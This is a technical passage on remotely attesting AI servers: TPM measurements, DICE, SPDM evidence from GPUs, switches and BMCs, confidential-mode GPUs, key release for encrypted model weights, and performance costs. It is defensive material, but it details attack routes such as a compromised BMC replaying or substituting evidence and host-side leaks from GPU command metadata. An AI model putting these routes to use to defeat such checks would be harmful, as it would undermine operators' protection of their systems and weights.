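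A compromised server could pass on a quote from a healthy neighbour's genuine TPM. In the scheme Fedorkow and colleagues describe, the manufacturer prevents this by putting the device's serial number in the certificates for both its identity key and its attestation key. The verifier connects to the device, which authenticates itself with its identity key, and checks that the certificate for the key that signed the quote has the same serial number. Owners who prefer not to depend on the manufacturer's keys can install their own, for instance by inspecting and programming each machine in a secure room before deployment.

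The TPM also runs firmware, which may have flaws. The Trusted Computing Group's *EK-Based Key Attestation with TPM Firmware Version* (2025) therefore suggests checking the TPM's firmware version before certifying an attestation key. Some TPMs offer an endorsement key that changes with the firmware, so its certificate is tied to one firmware version.

### What the registers cover

Each register covers a different part of start-up, so a change to one part doesn't affect the other registers. By convention, most registers come in pairs, with code in the even-numbered one and the matching settings in the odd-numbered one. The table lists the official assignments and the events that change each value, most of them from the UAPI Group's *Linux TPM PCR Registry*. The last column comes from NVIDIA's *TPM Measurements*, a page on the GB200 switch tray.

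| PCR | What it records | Legitimate events that change it | Does NVIDIA supply a reference value? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Start-up firmware and built-in drivers | Firmware update | Yes |
| 1 | Firmware settings, hardware details, boot order | New settings, replaced processor or memory | No |
| 2 | Start-up code from add-in cards | New card, update to a card's start-up code | No |
| 3 | Settings and data for that code | New card or card settings | No |
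| 4 | Bootloader, boot attempts and, on this tray, the kernel | Bootloader or kernel update | No |
| 5 | Bootloader settings, disk partition table | Repartitioning | No |
| 6 | Whatever the manufacturer chooses | Depends on the manufacturer | No |
| 7 | Secure Boot's state and its lists of keys and hashes | Certificate or forbidden-list update | Yes |

The operating system uses PCRs 8 to 15. On Linux, GRUB records its commands in PCR 8 and the files it reads in PCR 9, while PCR 10 protects the log of files that the kernel measures after start-up.

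On an AI server, PCR 2 covers code that a card supplies for the main processor to run during start-up, but it need not include the firmware that a GPU or network card runs on its own processors. The Trusted Computing Group requires start-up firmware to try to detect separate controllers such as a BMC and to record their presence, with details such as type and version. If a built-in component can report its own measurements over SPDM, the group recommends adding them to the TPM's record but does not require it, though a later edition may. A standards-compliant quote can therefore show that a BMC is present without including a hash of its firmware.

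### The missing reference values

According to NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, the company fills two of the RFC 9334 roles for its networking products by certifying the devices and publishing their approved measurements. For the switch tray, those measurements cover only PCRs 0 and 7 rather than the whole start-up.

According to NVIDIA's *TPM Reference Measurements*, the company publishes with each release only the register values that stay the same on every unit and in every configuration. It therefore omits PCR 1 and PCR 5, which depend on the customer's settings and disk layout. The omission of PCR 4 is more serious. NVIDIA's manual for the switch operating system says that PCR 4 records the Shim, GRUB and kernel that ran. Those are mostly the same on every tray with the same release. One likely obstacle to publishing a value is that PCR 4 also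 records boot attempts, so two trays with identical software could have different values if one had first tried to boot from another disk.

A verifier that relies on NVIDIA's two values can confirm that the tray has approved firmware and the expected Secure Boot policy, but it can't determine which kernel started. PCR 7 records the certificates that approved the start-up code, and an old kernel with a known flaw may have the same signer as the current one, in which case PCR 7 would still match its expected value. The verifier could detect the old kernel from PCR 4 if it had an expected value to compare against.

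The owner has to supply the rest.

- For PCR 4, the owner can calculate the measurements of Shim, GRUB and the kernel from the files in each approved release. This takes a suitable tool, because the standard way of measuring a start-up program leaves out parts of the file and an ordinary file hash won't match.
- For PCR 1, the Trusted Computing Group describes an administrator who configures the firmware settings, starts the machine and saves the resulting log entries as the "known good" baseline.
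- For PCRs 2, 3 and 5, the owner can record a trusted machine in the same way, once for each combination of cards and disk layout.
- For PCR 6, the owner needs an explanation from the manufacturer or a decision to ignore the register.

If the reference server already has an implant when its measurements are recorded, the implant's hash goes onto the approved list. Values calculated from signed release files avoid this problem, so an owner should prefer them wherever the tools allow it.

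The owner also has to decide which log entries matter. Fedorkow and colleagues mention booting from a removable drive, which one administrator may treat as a violation and another as an authorised repair. An owner who does none of this can still get passing attestation results if the verifier ignores PCRs 1 to 6. Measured boot reveals the "exact state" of a host after a restart, as Wisehart claims, only if the measurements are complete and somebody has approved a value for each one.

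### When a legitimate update breaks the match

A hash does not show how large a change was or who made it. If the vendor fixes a bug in the toy bootloader and its measurement goes from 12 to 20, the register ends at 665 mod 97 = 83. If the verifier's only reference value is 29, the fixed bootloader's 83 is as suspect as the tampered bootloader's 60.

Some PCR values change without any update. According to systemd's manual, certain machines include processor voltages or temperatures in PCRs 1 and 3, so a fixed reference value is useless for those registers on such machines. Security maintenance also changes PCR 7, whether it adds an entry to the forbidden list or replaces Microsoft's 2011 certificates with the 2023 edition. Replacing the certificates across a fleet changes PCR 7 on every machine.

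If a remote verifier finds a mismatch, the server does not receive its keys until somebody corrects the list. The consequences are worse when the owner has sealed a secret so that the TPM releases it only while chosen registers hold chosen values. Owners commonly seal disk encryption keys this way. After an unplanned change, the TPM does not release the key, and the server cannot open its disk without a recovery key.

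One remedy is for the owner to predict the new value before the update, by measuring the new bootloader's file as the firmware would and calculating that the register will read 83. During the rollout, the policy accepts both 29 and 83. The list of accepted values grows quickly when several components have more than one approved version. If the kernel also has two approved versions, with measurements of 45 and 50, the toy register has four valid results: 29, 34, 83 and 88.

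On Linux, an experimental systemd program, systemd-pcrlock, reads the event log from the last start-up, matches the entries with files that describe each approved component, and calculates the register values for every combination of components. It makes no prediction for a register with an entry it can't identify. openSUSE's *pcr-oracle(8)* describes a similar program.

Firmware measurements are harder to predict because vendors do not always publish them in advance. When they do not, systemd's manual recommends removing the firmware condition before the update and restoring it afterwards. An optional service can then lock the policy to whatever firmware is running at the next start. Until then, the disk key does not depend on PCRs 0 and 2, and if the new firmware is malicious, the service locks the policy to that malicious firmware. An operator of sensitive machines would do better to update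 one server first, check the result and use its measurements for the others.

The other remedy is a signed policy. The owner seals the secret to a public key, and the TPM releases it for any register values that the matching private key has signed. For each new release, the owner calculates the expected values, signs them and ships the signature with the update, so nobody has to reseal secrets on every server. Another systemd tool, systemd-measure, calculates and signs the expected values for PCR 11, which covers a kernel packaged in one file with the first programs it needs. PCR 11 was designed so that its values are easy to calculate in advance.

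Whoever holds the signing key can now approve any software. Wisehart notes that the key may belong to a central authority or to the server itself, but a server that holds its own key has to check its own updates, and an intruder who controls it might be able to sign a malicious one. Signed policies also bring back the rollback problem from secure boot, because an attacker who reinstalls an old kernel can still unlock the disk unless the policy includes a version counter in the TPM or the owner changes the key. systemd-pcrlock avoids this because each machine keeps a TPM-protected list of accepted values, and a new list replaces the old one, but every server has to refresh its list at every update.

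## Evidence from GPUs, switches and other devices in an AI server

A TPM quote need not cover the firmware of the GPUs, switch chips or BMC, so it can leave most of an AI server unchecked. On NVIDIA's GB200 switch tray, the TPM is only one of six parts that sign evidence. To check a whole AI server, a verifier has to collect evidence from each device, signed with a key that the device protects.

### Keys that change with the firmware

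Many small controllers have no TPM. For these, the Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) sets out a simpler scheme, DICE, which needs little more than a secret number and a hash function. DICE runs each time the device resets.

1. The DICE engine, a small piece of trusted logic or code, reads a secret that is unique to the device.
2. It hashes the first code that will run after it.
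3. It combines the secret and the hash with a one-way function, which nobody can feasibly run backwards.
4. It blocks access to the secret and erases any copies from memory.
5. It starts the code and hands it the combined value, called the compound device identifier (CDI).

The manufacturer may choose the function. One option in the specification is

CDI = HMAC(device secret, H(first code))

where H is an ordinary hash and HMAC is a hash that also takes a key, here the device secret.

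The toy hash from the previous section, (31a + b) mod 97, shows what this achieves. If the device secret is 7 and the first code's measurement is 12, the CDI is 229 mod 97 = 35. If an attacker alters the code and its measurement becomes 13, the CDI is 36, so the altered code never receives 35. It could still calculate 35 in this example by recovering the secret from 36 and 13, because the toy function is easy to reverse, but a real one-way function prevents this.

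The device then uses the CDI to generate keys. Google's *Remote attestation of disaggregated machines* (2024) describes an arrangement in which the manufacturer certifies a permanent device key, and the device key certifies an "alias" key that is specific to the firmware. The alias key's certificate chain contains the device's serial number and a measurement of its firmware, so a verifier that receives a signature from the alias key can tell which chip signed and which firmware it was running. The process can continue upwards. Gonda, a Google engineer, explains that each layer takes a measurement and certificate from the layer before it and produces the same for the next.

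A security patch changes the CDI just as malware does, so the keys change at each update. The verifier therefore needs the permanent device key to recognise the chip. Some manufacturers can update the DICE engine itself, and the CDI does not reflect those updates. Depending on how the factory installed the device secret, the manufacturer or owner may keep a copy. Anyone with that copy could calculate the CDI for approved firmware and impersonate the device.

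### How one component questions another

SPDM, maintained by the industry body DMTF, is the standard set of messages for requesting this evidence. The two components involved, called the requester and the responder, first agree on a protocol version, features and algorithms. The requester can then fetch the responder's certificates, send a challenge that only the holder of the private key can sign, and request measurements signed together with a nonce.

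A device can support SPDM without providing certificates, answering challenges or reporting measurements. OpenPRoT, an open-source project for root-of-trust firmware, notes that these functions are all optional in the standard, which requires only the opening negotiation and a message for delayed answers. The standard also permits unsigned measurements, which anyone on the path could alter, so a buyer should ask specifically for signed ones. NVIDIA (2025) lists all three optional functions, with SHA-384 hashes and P-384 signatures, for networking devices that include its BlueField-3 DPU and its ConnectX-7, ConnectX-8 and ConnectX-9 network cards.

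These products use SPDM 1.1. DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025) had reached version 1.4 by May 2025, so an operator with equipment from several makers needs a verifier that handles several versions.

### Six signers on one switch tray

NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View* documents the GB200 switch tray in unusual detail. Most of the tray's signers are separate root-of-trust chips, each beside the component it measures.

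| Signer | What its evidence covers |
|---|---|
| Root-of-trust chip for the BMC | The BMC's firmware |
| Root-of-trust chip for the programmable logic | The file that configures the logic |
| Root-of-trust chip for the main processor | The UEFI start-up firmware |
| Root-of-trust chips for the two NVSwitches (one each) | The switch firmware |
| TPM | The bootloaders and some UEFI settings |

Each root-of-trust chip measures two flash chips, because every component keeps two copies of its firmware, and also measures its own firmware.

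The BMC collects these chips' evidence over SPDM. A verifier outside the tray then reads it from the BMC through the ComponentIntegrity part of Redfish, a standard web interface for managing servers.

1. The verifier logs in to the BMC over its management port and reads the ComponentIntegrity list, which names the five root-of-trust chips.
2. It downloads the certificate chain of the chip it wants to check.
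3. It requests that chip's measurements and includes a nonce.
4. The BMC passes the request on and returns the address of a task. The verifier checks the task until it is complete.
5. The verifier downloads the signed measurements, checks the signature and nonce, and compares the measurements with NVIDIA's reference values.

The TPM is not in the list in step 1. The TPM's quote comes through the tray's operating system, so a full check needs both routes.

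NVIDIA publishes one signed file of reference values for each of the tray's three update packages. The BMC package also contains firmware for the programmable logic, so an operator who updates only one of the two may end up with a combination that matches no file. The files are also written for a tray whose two flash copies are identical, which may not be the case halfway through an update. Some measurements, such as serial numbers, have no reference value. NVIDIA tells verifiers to ignore these in the comparison, but they still help establish which tray produced the evidence.

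### What a compromised BMC can and cannot do

An intruder who controls the BMC controls the only route to five of the six signers, but the signatures limit what the intruder can do. The BMC does not hold the root-of-trust chips' private keys, so it cannot change a measurement without invalidating the signature, and any certificate it made up would not chain to NVIDIA's root. It also cannot hide a change to its own flash by editing the report, because a separate chip measures that flash and signs the result. That measurement would not detect malware that exists only in the BMC's working memory, because the flash would still match.

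The BMC does, however, decide what reaches the verifier.

- It can withhold evidence or leave a chip off the ComponentIntegrity list. A verifier that takes its list of parts from the BMC would not notice the missing one.
- It can replay an old answer if it chooses the nonce. The tray's operating system offers a second way to request the same evidence, in which the nonce is optional, and the BMC generates one if the caller does not. A compromised BMC could then return evidence that it saved before the attack.
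- It can substitute another device's evidence. For example, it could forward the request to a healthy tray, or answer for the second NVSwitch with evidence from the first. Both switches should run the same firmware and share one set of reference values, so the comparison would succeed.

A verifier can counter all three if it always supplies its own nonce, keeps its own inventory of parts, and checks that each certificate belongs to the exact chip in the inventory. It should treat a missing answer as a failure.

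The BlueField DPU uses the same interface. NVIDIA's *DPU BMC SPDM Attestation via Redfish* lists two signers, one for the DPU's processors and network functions and one for its BMC. The instructions require the client to generate a nonce for every request, yet the first sample command omits it. The sample commands also log in as root without checking the BMC's web certificate. Signatures protect the measurements even over an insecure connection, but an operator who copied the commands into a script could send the root password to an impostor.

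### Google's policy for each machine

Google's design starts from the inventory. The company last updated its description in May 2024 and warns that its practices may have changed since.

Google's management system generates a signed policy for every machine that lists each root of trust the machine should contain. Each entry gives the chip's unique identity, the root certificate that should validate its signatures, its expected firmware, the expected measurement of each boot stage, and its physical location. When a technician swaps a part or the company assigns new software, the system generates a new policy and revokes the old one.

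The verifier sends each root of trust a nonce and compares the answers with the policy. The BMC or another component on the machine carries the messages, but Google gives it no privileges in the attestation. If a chip were omitted or came from another machine, the answers would not match the policy. NVIDIA's reference files alone cannot provide this protection because every unit of a product matches the same files.

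Google stores the policy on the machine it describes. A signature prevents the machine from altering the policy, and a revocation number lets the verifier reject an old one. The verifier stores the revocation list and the public keys for checking policy signatures locally, so it can check a machine without contacting any other service. Google chose this arrangement to keep its job schedulers available during outages.

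A machine that fails receives no customer work. An automated system tries to reinstall the machine's software and alerts the repair staff. According to Google, most failures come from bugs in software rollouts rather than attacks, so a rise in failures automatically stops the rollout.

The design depends on accurate records. A healthy machine will fail the check if the management system has the wrong serial number for its network card, and an intruder who can edit the records can make a bad machine pass. Google can maintain such records because it controls its fleet and software. An owner of a few purchased racks would have to build a smaller set from delivery records and a first inspection.

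### How an NVIDIA GPU proves its state

The best public account of GPU attestation comes from Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) at IBM Research and Ohio State University. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, they worked out how it operates by modifying NVIDIA's open-source drivers, intercepting messages and comparing the results with patents. Their server had eight H100 GPUs, but they could attach only one at a time to a protected virtual machine.

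Gu and colleagues studied the GPU in confidential computing mode, where it works with a confidential VM, a virtual machine inside a trusted execution environment. Even the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) cannot read the confidential VM's memory. Intel's version of this technology is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. In confidential mode, the GPU blocks the host from most of its memory and exchanges encrypted data with the confidential VM. Gu and colleagues state that code and data must be unencrypted in GPU memory while the GPU works on them, although some descriptions of this mode say that the memory is encrypted. Access controls and the difficulty of probing memory inside the chip package protect the code and data there.

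The GPU has its own secure boot chain, which Gu and colleagues took partly from an NVIDIA engineer's post on the company's forum.

1. On boards that have one, an external root-of-trust chip checks the firmware of the Foundation Security Processor, a small processor inside the GPU. The GPU's own boot ROM checks the same firmware.
2. The Foundation Security Processor checks the first code for the GPU System Processor, which manages the GPU. This code arrives with the driver on the host, so its signature matters.
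3. That first code loads and checks the rest of the management firmware.
4. The GPU System Processor starts SEC2, a security processor that decrypts and verifies incoming data.

The researchers could not observe the last handover because it takes place inside the chip. They also could not determine which processor produces the attestation report, because an NVIDIA talk names the Foundation Security Processor and the patents name SEC2. They consider the difference unimportant for security, since both processors are inside the trusted boundary.

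During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into the GPU's fuses. At start-up, the GPU derives a second key, the attestation key, from a fused secret and firmware measurements, much as in DICE. The identity key signs the attestation key's certificate, and the attestation key signs the attestation reports. A chain of five certificates links each report to NVIDIA.

| Certificate | Where the verifier gets it | Role |
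|---|---|---|
| Root | The driver, but the verifier substitutes its own copy | Anchors the chain |
| Model | The driver | Links the root to the provisioner |
| Provisioner | The driver | Certifies individual GPUs |
| Device identity | The GPU | Identifies one genuine GPU |
| Attestation | The GPU | Contains the public key that checks reports |

The verifier needs its own copy of the root because an intruder who controlled the driver could otherwise supply an entire false chain. The verifier checks every signature in the chain and queries NVIDIA's online service to see whether the company has revoked any certificates in it.

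It then requests the report, which contains 64 measurement records and data identifying the GPU's driver and its VBIOS, the firmware in the GPU's flash. Each record includes a hash of a component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. The verifier uses the two identifiers to download the matching reference integrity manifests (RIMs) from NVIDIA, checks their signatures against a separate certificate chain, and compares the records with the approved values. If they all match, the user can switch the GPU to its READY state, in which it accepts work. Software in the confidential VM makes that switch, so a start-up script that ignored the result could make the GPU accept work even if the check had failed.

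A mismatch can result from a fault rather than an attack. Google's *Confidential VM attestation* lists a known fault in which GPU attestation fails on record 9, and the workaround is to stop the virtual machine fully and start it again. An operator who automated that workaround for every mismatch would also dismiss those caused by attacks.

The word "driver" in the GPU's attestation report is misleading. In a discussion on NVIDIA's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user said that attestation still passed after they loaded a modified driver. The reply explained that the "driver" measurements cover firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, and that NVIDIA's attestation does not check the driver on the host directly. But the host driver negotiates the keys that protect all traffic with the GPU, so a malicious driver could leak those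 keys while the GPU still passed attestation. Evidence about the driver therefore has to come from the CPU side.

### What the host can still see

The confidential VM and GPU exchange data through a shared buffer in ordinary host memory. Gu and colleagues tested what an attacker on the host could learn or change.

They first scanned the GPU's control registers, small storage locations that software uses to configure the chip. The host accesses these registers through a 16-megabyte window, which took about 4.2 million four-byte reads to scan in each mode.

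| Result of a read | Normal mode | Confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Non-zero value | 7.94% | 0.02% (1,042 locations) |
| Error | 80.25% | 0.19% |
| Zero | The remainder | 99.78% |

The firewall works on most of the window, and a reader who gets a zero cannot tell whether a register exists at that address. Nobody outside NVIDIA knows what all 1,042 readable locations do. Some support ordinary management, and the scan found no secrets in any of them. Gu and colleagues ask NVIDIA to document the locations, which would let outsiders judge the risk.

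The encrypted traffic had more definite gaps. The driver sends commands to the GPU System Processor through a queue in shared memory. It encrypts each command's contents but not its metadata, such as sequence numbers and pointers to the next command. The table of the queue's memory addresses begins with the table's own address, so an attacker on the host can find the queue by scanning memory page by page for one that starts with its own address. The attacker can use the metadata to follow the driver's activity and sometimes infer the type of command. Changing the pointers might also let the attacker make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands.

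An observer could also use timing to estimate the size of transfers between the driver and the GPU System Processor. Among 4,394 transfers, those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 8 to 256 bytes. When the GPU erases freed memory, it signals completion through an unprotected value. An attacker could falsify this value, and the driver might then treat memory as erased when it is not.

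The researchers did not extract any model weights, and they could not fully examine the path that carries weights because it runs through NVIDIA's closed-source CUDA software. They could see that CUDA obtains encryption keys for this path, but had to infer how it uses them. They reported their findings to NVIDIA. A passing attestation report would not reveal any of these weaknesses, because they are part of the approved design.

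An operator whose model spans several GPUs has to check separately whether traffic between them is encrypted, because the system may be called "confidential" either way. On the H100, NVIDIA's multi-GPU mode encrypts traffic between the processor and the GPUs but, for speed, leaves traffic between the GPUs unencrypted. The newer Blackwell generation can encrypt both.

### Tying the GPU to the confidential VM

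A valid GPU report shows that a genuine GPU signed a fresh nonce, but not that this GPU is doing the work for a particular virtual machine (VM). *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* reports that researchers have used a borrowed report to impersonate a protected GPU. A check run inside the confidential VM also provides assurance only within that VM, so a key service elsewhere needs proof that the VM ran the check honestly.

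The usual solution is to put the GPU's evidence inside the CPU's. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a version for Intel machines that puts the GPU report in the CPU quote's user-data field. That field holds only 64 bytes, so it has to contain a hash of the report rather than the full report. A typical exchange would run like this.

1. The verifier sends the confidential VM a nonce.
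2. Software in the VM collects a report from every attached GPU, each with a nonce.
3. The software hashes the reports together with the verifier's nonce, and places the hash in the user-data field.
4. The CPU's attestation system signs a quote that contains the hash and the VM's own start-up measurements.
5. The verifier checks the quote, recalculates the hash from the GPU reports it received, and then checks each report.

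Nobody can now remove or replace a GPU report undetected on the way to the verifier, because the hash would no longer match the quote. *C8s* (2026), a design for clusters of confidential machines, also treats the CPU as the anchor, because a GPU can use confidential mode only with a CPU that has its own trusted execution environment.

The hash alone does not prove that the GPU is attached to the machine. Malicious software in the VM could obtain a report from a GPU elsewhere and include its hash. The verifier rules this out by checking the VM's measurements, which show whether approved software collected the reports. The measurements must also cover the GPU driver, because if they include only the VM's firmware and kernel, an attacker could replace the driver on disk. Participants in the forum discussion therefore suggested dm-verity, a Linux feature that checks every block of a disk against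 one approved hash. If the measurements include that hash, a modified driver cannot load undetected.

Everything now rests on the CPU's quote. An attacker who can forge it can attach any GPU report to any virtual machine.

Intel recommends combined attestation over checking the GPU alone, and its online verifier can handle both parts. But it forwards the GPU evidence to NVIDIA's verifier, so one verdict may depend on two companies' services, neither of which an air-gapped site can reach. Intel also warns that a nonce may expire if the services respond slowly, and advises programmers to retry. The format of the combined verdict is not yet settled. IETF's draft *TDX+C-GPU EAR profile* (2026) proposes one for Intel confidential VMs with NVIDIA GPUs in Microsoft's Azure cloud.

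### What confidential mode costs

Attestation takes seconds. Most of the performance loss comes from the encryption that confidential mode adds, and published estimates of that loss range from almost nothing to more than half of a GPU's output.

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the more careful comparison. They used one server with two Intel processors and eight B200 GPUs, and ran each workload with confidential mode on and off, on the same disks and GPUs. They restarted the machine between runs, after an early test without a restart had shown a 16 per cent performance loss on a workload where the real loss was 2 per cent. Both work for Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits from low figures, but they report bad results as well as good ones.

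| Workload | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|
| One GPU, standard serving software (Qwen3-8B) | 34–39% less output |
| One GPU, patched software (Qwen2.5-72B) | Usually about 1% or less, 6.5% at worst |
| Four GPUs, tuned (MiniMax-M2.7) | 1.5% less output |
| Eight GPUs, tuned (MiniMax-M2.7) | 2.8% and 3.6% less output in two sessions |
| Training on eight GPUs, 16-bit arithmetic | 11–13% more time per step |
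| Training on eight GPUs, 8-bit arithmetic | 24% more time per step |

The arithmetic on the GPU runs at almost the same speed in both modes. The delays arise where data or commands leave a chip. Each time the processor submits a piece of work to the GPU, encryption of the command channel adds about 12 microseconds:

extra time per step ≈ number of submissions × 12 µs

In one test, the serving software made about 185 submissions for each step of text generation. The formula gives an added delay of 2.2 milliseconds per step, close to the measured 2.28. The delay lengthened each step from 4.51 milliseconds to 6.79 and cut output by a third. Bundling many submissions into one avoids most of it. The 34–39 per cent loss has a related cause. Confidential mode makes the processor wait for each generated token to be copied back. The patch moves that copying to a separate thread so the GPU can keep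 working.

Encrypting traffic between GPUs reduced bandwidth by 10 to 18 per cent in most of the tests, and software cannot remove this overhead. The effect on users depends on the workload. With 1,024 tokens of input on eight GPUs, the performance loss fell from 14.4 per cent for answers of 256 tokens to about 1 per cent for answers of 2,048, because processing the input requires the most traffic between GPUs and longer answers spread that overhead over more tokens. The 1 per cent figure is uncertain because single runs varied by about two percentage points.

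Two other slowdowns matter when planning a cluster. Copying data into a GPU slowed from 51.6 to 3.5 gigabytes per second, so 100 gigabytes of weights would take about 29 seconds to load rather than 2. Confidential mode also blocks network cards from reading and writing GPU memory directly, so transfers between servers have to pass through the processors. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how much this slows a model that spans several servers.

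*ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher losses on one H200, the previous generation of GPU. The tests ran Llama 3.1 8B with 128 tokens of input and 128 of output, and compared an Intel confidential VM with an ordinary one. The loss of output in confidential mode fell from 62.8 to 35.0 per cent as the number of requests in a batch rose from 1 to 64. A small model with short answers and small batches is close to the worst case, since the GPU finishes each step quickly and fixed delays take up a larger share of the time. The loss at the largest batch size is similar to the one Asad and Grunseid measured with standard software. An operator should therefore test its own model and software version before planning for a loss of either 2 or 40 per cent.

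Schambach and colleagues also timed attestation, which the Blackwell benchmark did not cover. Over 100 runs, attesting the confidential VM and its GPU together took 1.16 seconds on average, from collecting the evidence to receiving the verdict. This is close to a minimum, because the verifier ran on the same server and Intel's certificates were already cached locally. They also skipped Intel's quote verification, because their pre-production processor used a different root key, and skipped the GPU measurements that their verifier did not recognise. A complete check over a real network would take longer, but even several seconds would matter little for a server that attests once at start-up and then runs for weeks.

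## Releasing keys on proof and checking again while the workload runs

Attestation protects a model only if a server must pass it before it can run the model. A key service ensures this by withholding the key to the encrypted weights until the server passes. Someone who steals the disk can't read the weights, and a server with altered firmware never receives the key.

### One model, from encrypted file to first request

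NVIDIA released the first production version of its reference architecture for this in May 2026, according to its *Reference Implementations*. The architecture uses Confidential Containers, an open-source project that brings confidential VMs to Kubernetes, the software many data centres use to assign work to servers. Kubernetes runs work in units called pods, and the pods on one server normally share its kernel. Confidential Containers uses another open-source program, Kata Containers, to start a small confidential VM for each pod.

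NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* and *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describe how a company can run its model in a customer's data centre without letting the customer's administrators copy the weights.

1. The model's owner encrypts the weights, signs the software image that will serve the model, and writes a key-release policy. The data centre's operator and the supplier of the confidential-computing software register reference values for the VM, the image and the GPU's state.
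2. Kubernetes picks a server with suitable hardware, and Kata starts the pod in a confidential VM with a GPU attached.
3. Software in the VM contacts the Key Broker Service, which runs elsewhere. It obtains a fresh nonce and collects signed evidence from the CPU and the GPU.
4. The broker forwards the evidence to an Attestation Service, which compares it with the reference values. This service can pass the GPU's part to NVIDIA's online verifier.
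5. If everything matches, the broker returns a token that records the result.
6. The VM presents the token and asks for the model's key. The broker fetches the key from a key-management system and sends it over an encrypted channel.
7. The VM decrypts the weights in protected memory, and the model starts to accept requests.

The broker, the Attestation Service and the store of reference values form a package called Trustee. According to NVIDIA's *Attestation*, Trustee by default refuses any client that has not presented valid evidence from a trusted execution environment. A second policy, inside the VM, limits what the host may ask the VM to do. Without it, an administrator could wait for the key to arrive and then request a command line inside the pod.

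The design also deals with the GPU driver, which the GPU's report does not cover. In NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template*, the driver exists only inside the VM. The VM's disk uses dm-verity, so the CPU's evidence can reveal a modified driver.

Whoever administers Trustee can add a doctored VM's measurements to the reference values and obtain the key. If the customer's administrators run it, the scheme doesn't protect the weights from the people it was meant to exclude. The model's owner therefore needs to control the broker, or at least its policy and reference values.

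Before going live, an operator should also confirm that the broker withholds keys when it should. NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* recommends tampering with the pod's launch settings, taking the GPU out of confidential mode, letting the revocation data expire and shutting down the broker. The pod should not receive the key in any of these cases. The test client in NVIDIA's setup guide always sends fake evidence, so the broker should refuse it. If an operator loosened the policy until that client succeeded, the broker would give keys to anyone.

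### What the architecture does not protect

NVIDIA lists several risks that remain.

- **Flaws in the application.** A bug in the program that serves the model may let its users read files that they shouldn't.
- **Availability.** The customer can refuse to start the pod, or stop it at any time.
- **Network connections and storage.** Applications have to encrypt their own traffic, and a hostile host can attach malicious storage or withhold data.
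- **Settings that Kubernetes supplies.** An administrator can change environment variables and configuration files unless they arrive as secrets from Trustee. If the model server reads the address for its logs from such a variable, the administrator could redirect the logs.
- **Most physical attacks.** NVIDIA's advice is to keep the servers in physically secure data centres.

The last exclusion is hard to reconcile with the rest of the documentation, which lists edge sites among the places where customers might use the architecture. A server in a vehicle or a temporary building does not meet NVIDIA's condition.

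### Sealing a key to the machine's state

With sealing, the server's own TPM releases a secret only while chosen PCRs hold chosen values. The TPM encrypts the secret so that only this chip can recover it. The server stores the encrypted secret on its disk and returns it to the TPM at each start.

In the toy example from the section on measured boot, the approved bootloader and kernel left the register at 29, and the tampered bootloader left it at 60. A secret sealed to 29 therefore stays locked after the tampered boot. Once the server has unlocked its disk, it can extend the register again, say with a measurement of 1, which changes the value to 900 mod 97 = 27. A program that starts later then can't unseal the secret until the machine restarts.

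Wisehart suggests sealing a server's identity key as well as its disk key. A server that starts in a bad state then can't prove its identity to other machines, so it loses access to the rest of the network even if nobody has noticed the tampering.

Sealing needs no network, which makes it attractive for an isolated site. But the decision to release the secret happens entirely on the machine, so if researchers find a flaw in an approved kernel, the TPM keeps releasing the secret until the owner changes the rule on that machine. A key broker can refuse the kernel from the next request onwards. A thief who takes the whole server also takes the TPM, so the server will unlock its own disk wherever it starts unless the rule also requires a PIN or something else kept apart from the server. On an ordinary server, the key also ends up in host memory, where an administrator can read it.

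### Tying the verdict to the model

The evidence described so far covers the machine and its software. Encryption links that evidence to the model, because the released key opens only files encrypted with it. Signatures add another link. NVIDIA signs each model version in its online catalogue using a standard from the Open Source Security Foundation, and a start-up script can check the signature before loading the weights. Neither encryption nor a signature shows how the model was trained or how it scored on a test.

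*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extends attestation to such claims. It treats each claim as a statement about an operation, its inputs and its outputs. For a benchmark score, the operation is the evaluation, the inputs are the model, its tokenizer (which turns text into numbers) and the test data, and the output is the score. Software in a confidential VM hashes the inputs, runs the evaluation and hashes the result. It puts these hashes into the CPU's signed quote together with a challenge and, if the operation used a GPU, the GPU's attestation token. A regulator can then confirm, without seeing the weights, that this model got this score on this test.

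Training data is harder to hash because it may not fit into protected memory. Training software reads records from disk in random order, and a hostile host could change a record after the VM had hashed the file but before training used it. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record as the program reads it, and multiplies the hashes together:

dataset hash = h(record 1, 1) × h(record 2, 2) × … mod q

where q is a large prime and the second item in each bracket is the record's position. If three records hash to 5, 7 and 11 and q is 97, the result is 385 mod 97 = 94 in any reading order. If the host swaps the first two records on disk, each appears with the wrong position and has a different hash, perhaps 6 and 9. The result becomes 594 mod 97 = 12, which reveals the swap.

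The researchers tested PAL\*M on an Intel server with one H100 and averaged five runs. In the table, the baseline is the same workload in a confidential VM without PAL\*M, and any dataset stays on disk.

| Operation | Without PAL\*M | With PAL\*M | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating statistics for a large text dataset | 331.7 min | 577.0 min | 74% |
| Training GPT-2 | 401.2 min | 425.0 min | 6% |
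| Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B | 258.1 min | 261.7 min | 1% |
| Compressing Llama-3.1-8B (quantization) | 773.8 s | 812.9 s | 5% |
| Testing Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark | 7.8 min | 8.8 min | 13% |
| One prompt to Llama-3.1-8B | 14.5 s | 43.3 s | 198% |
| A session of 50 prompts | 227.0 s | 256.2 s | 13% |

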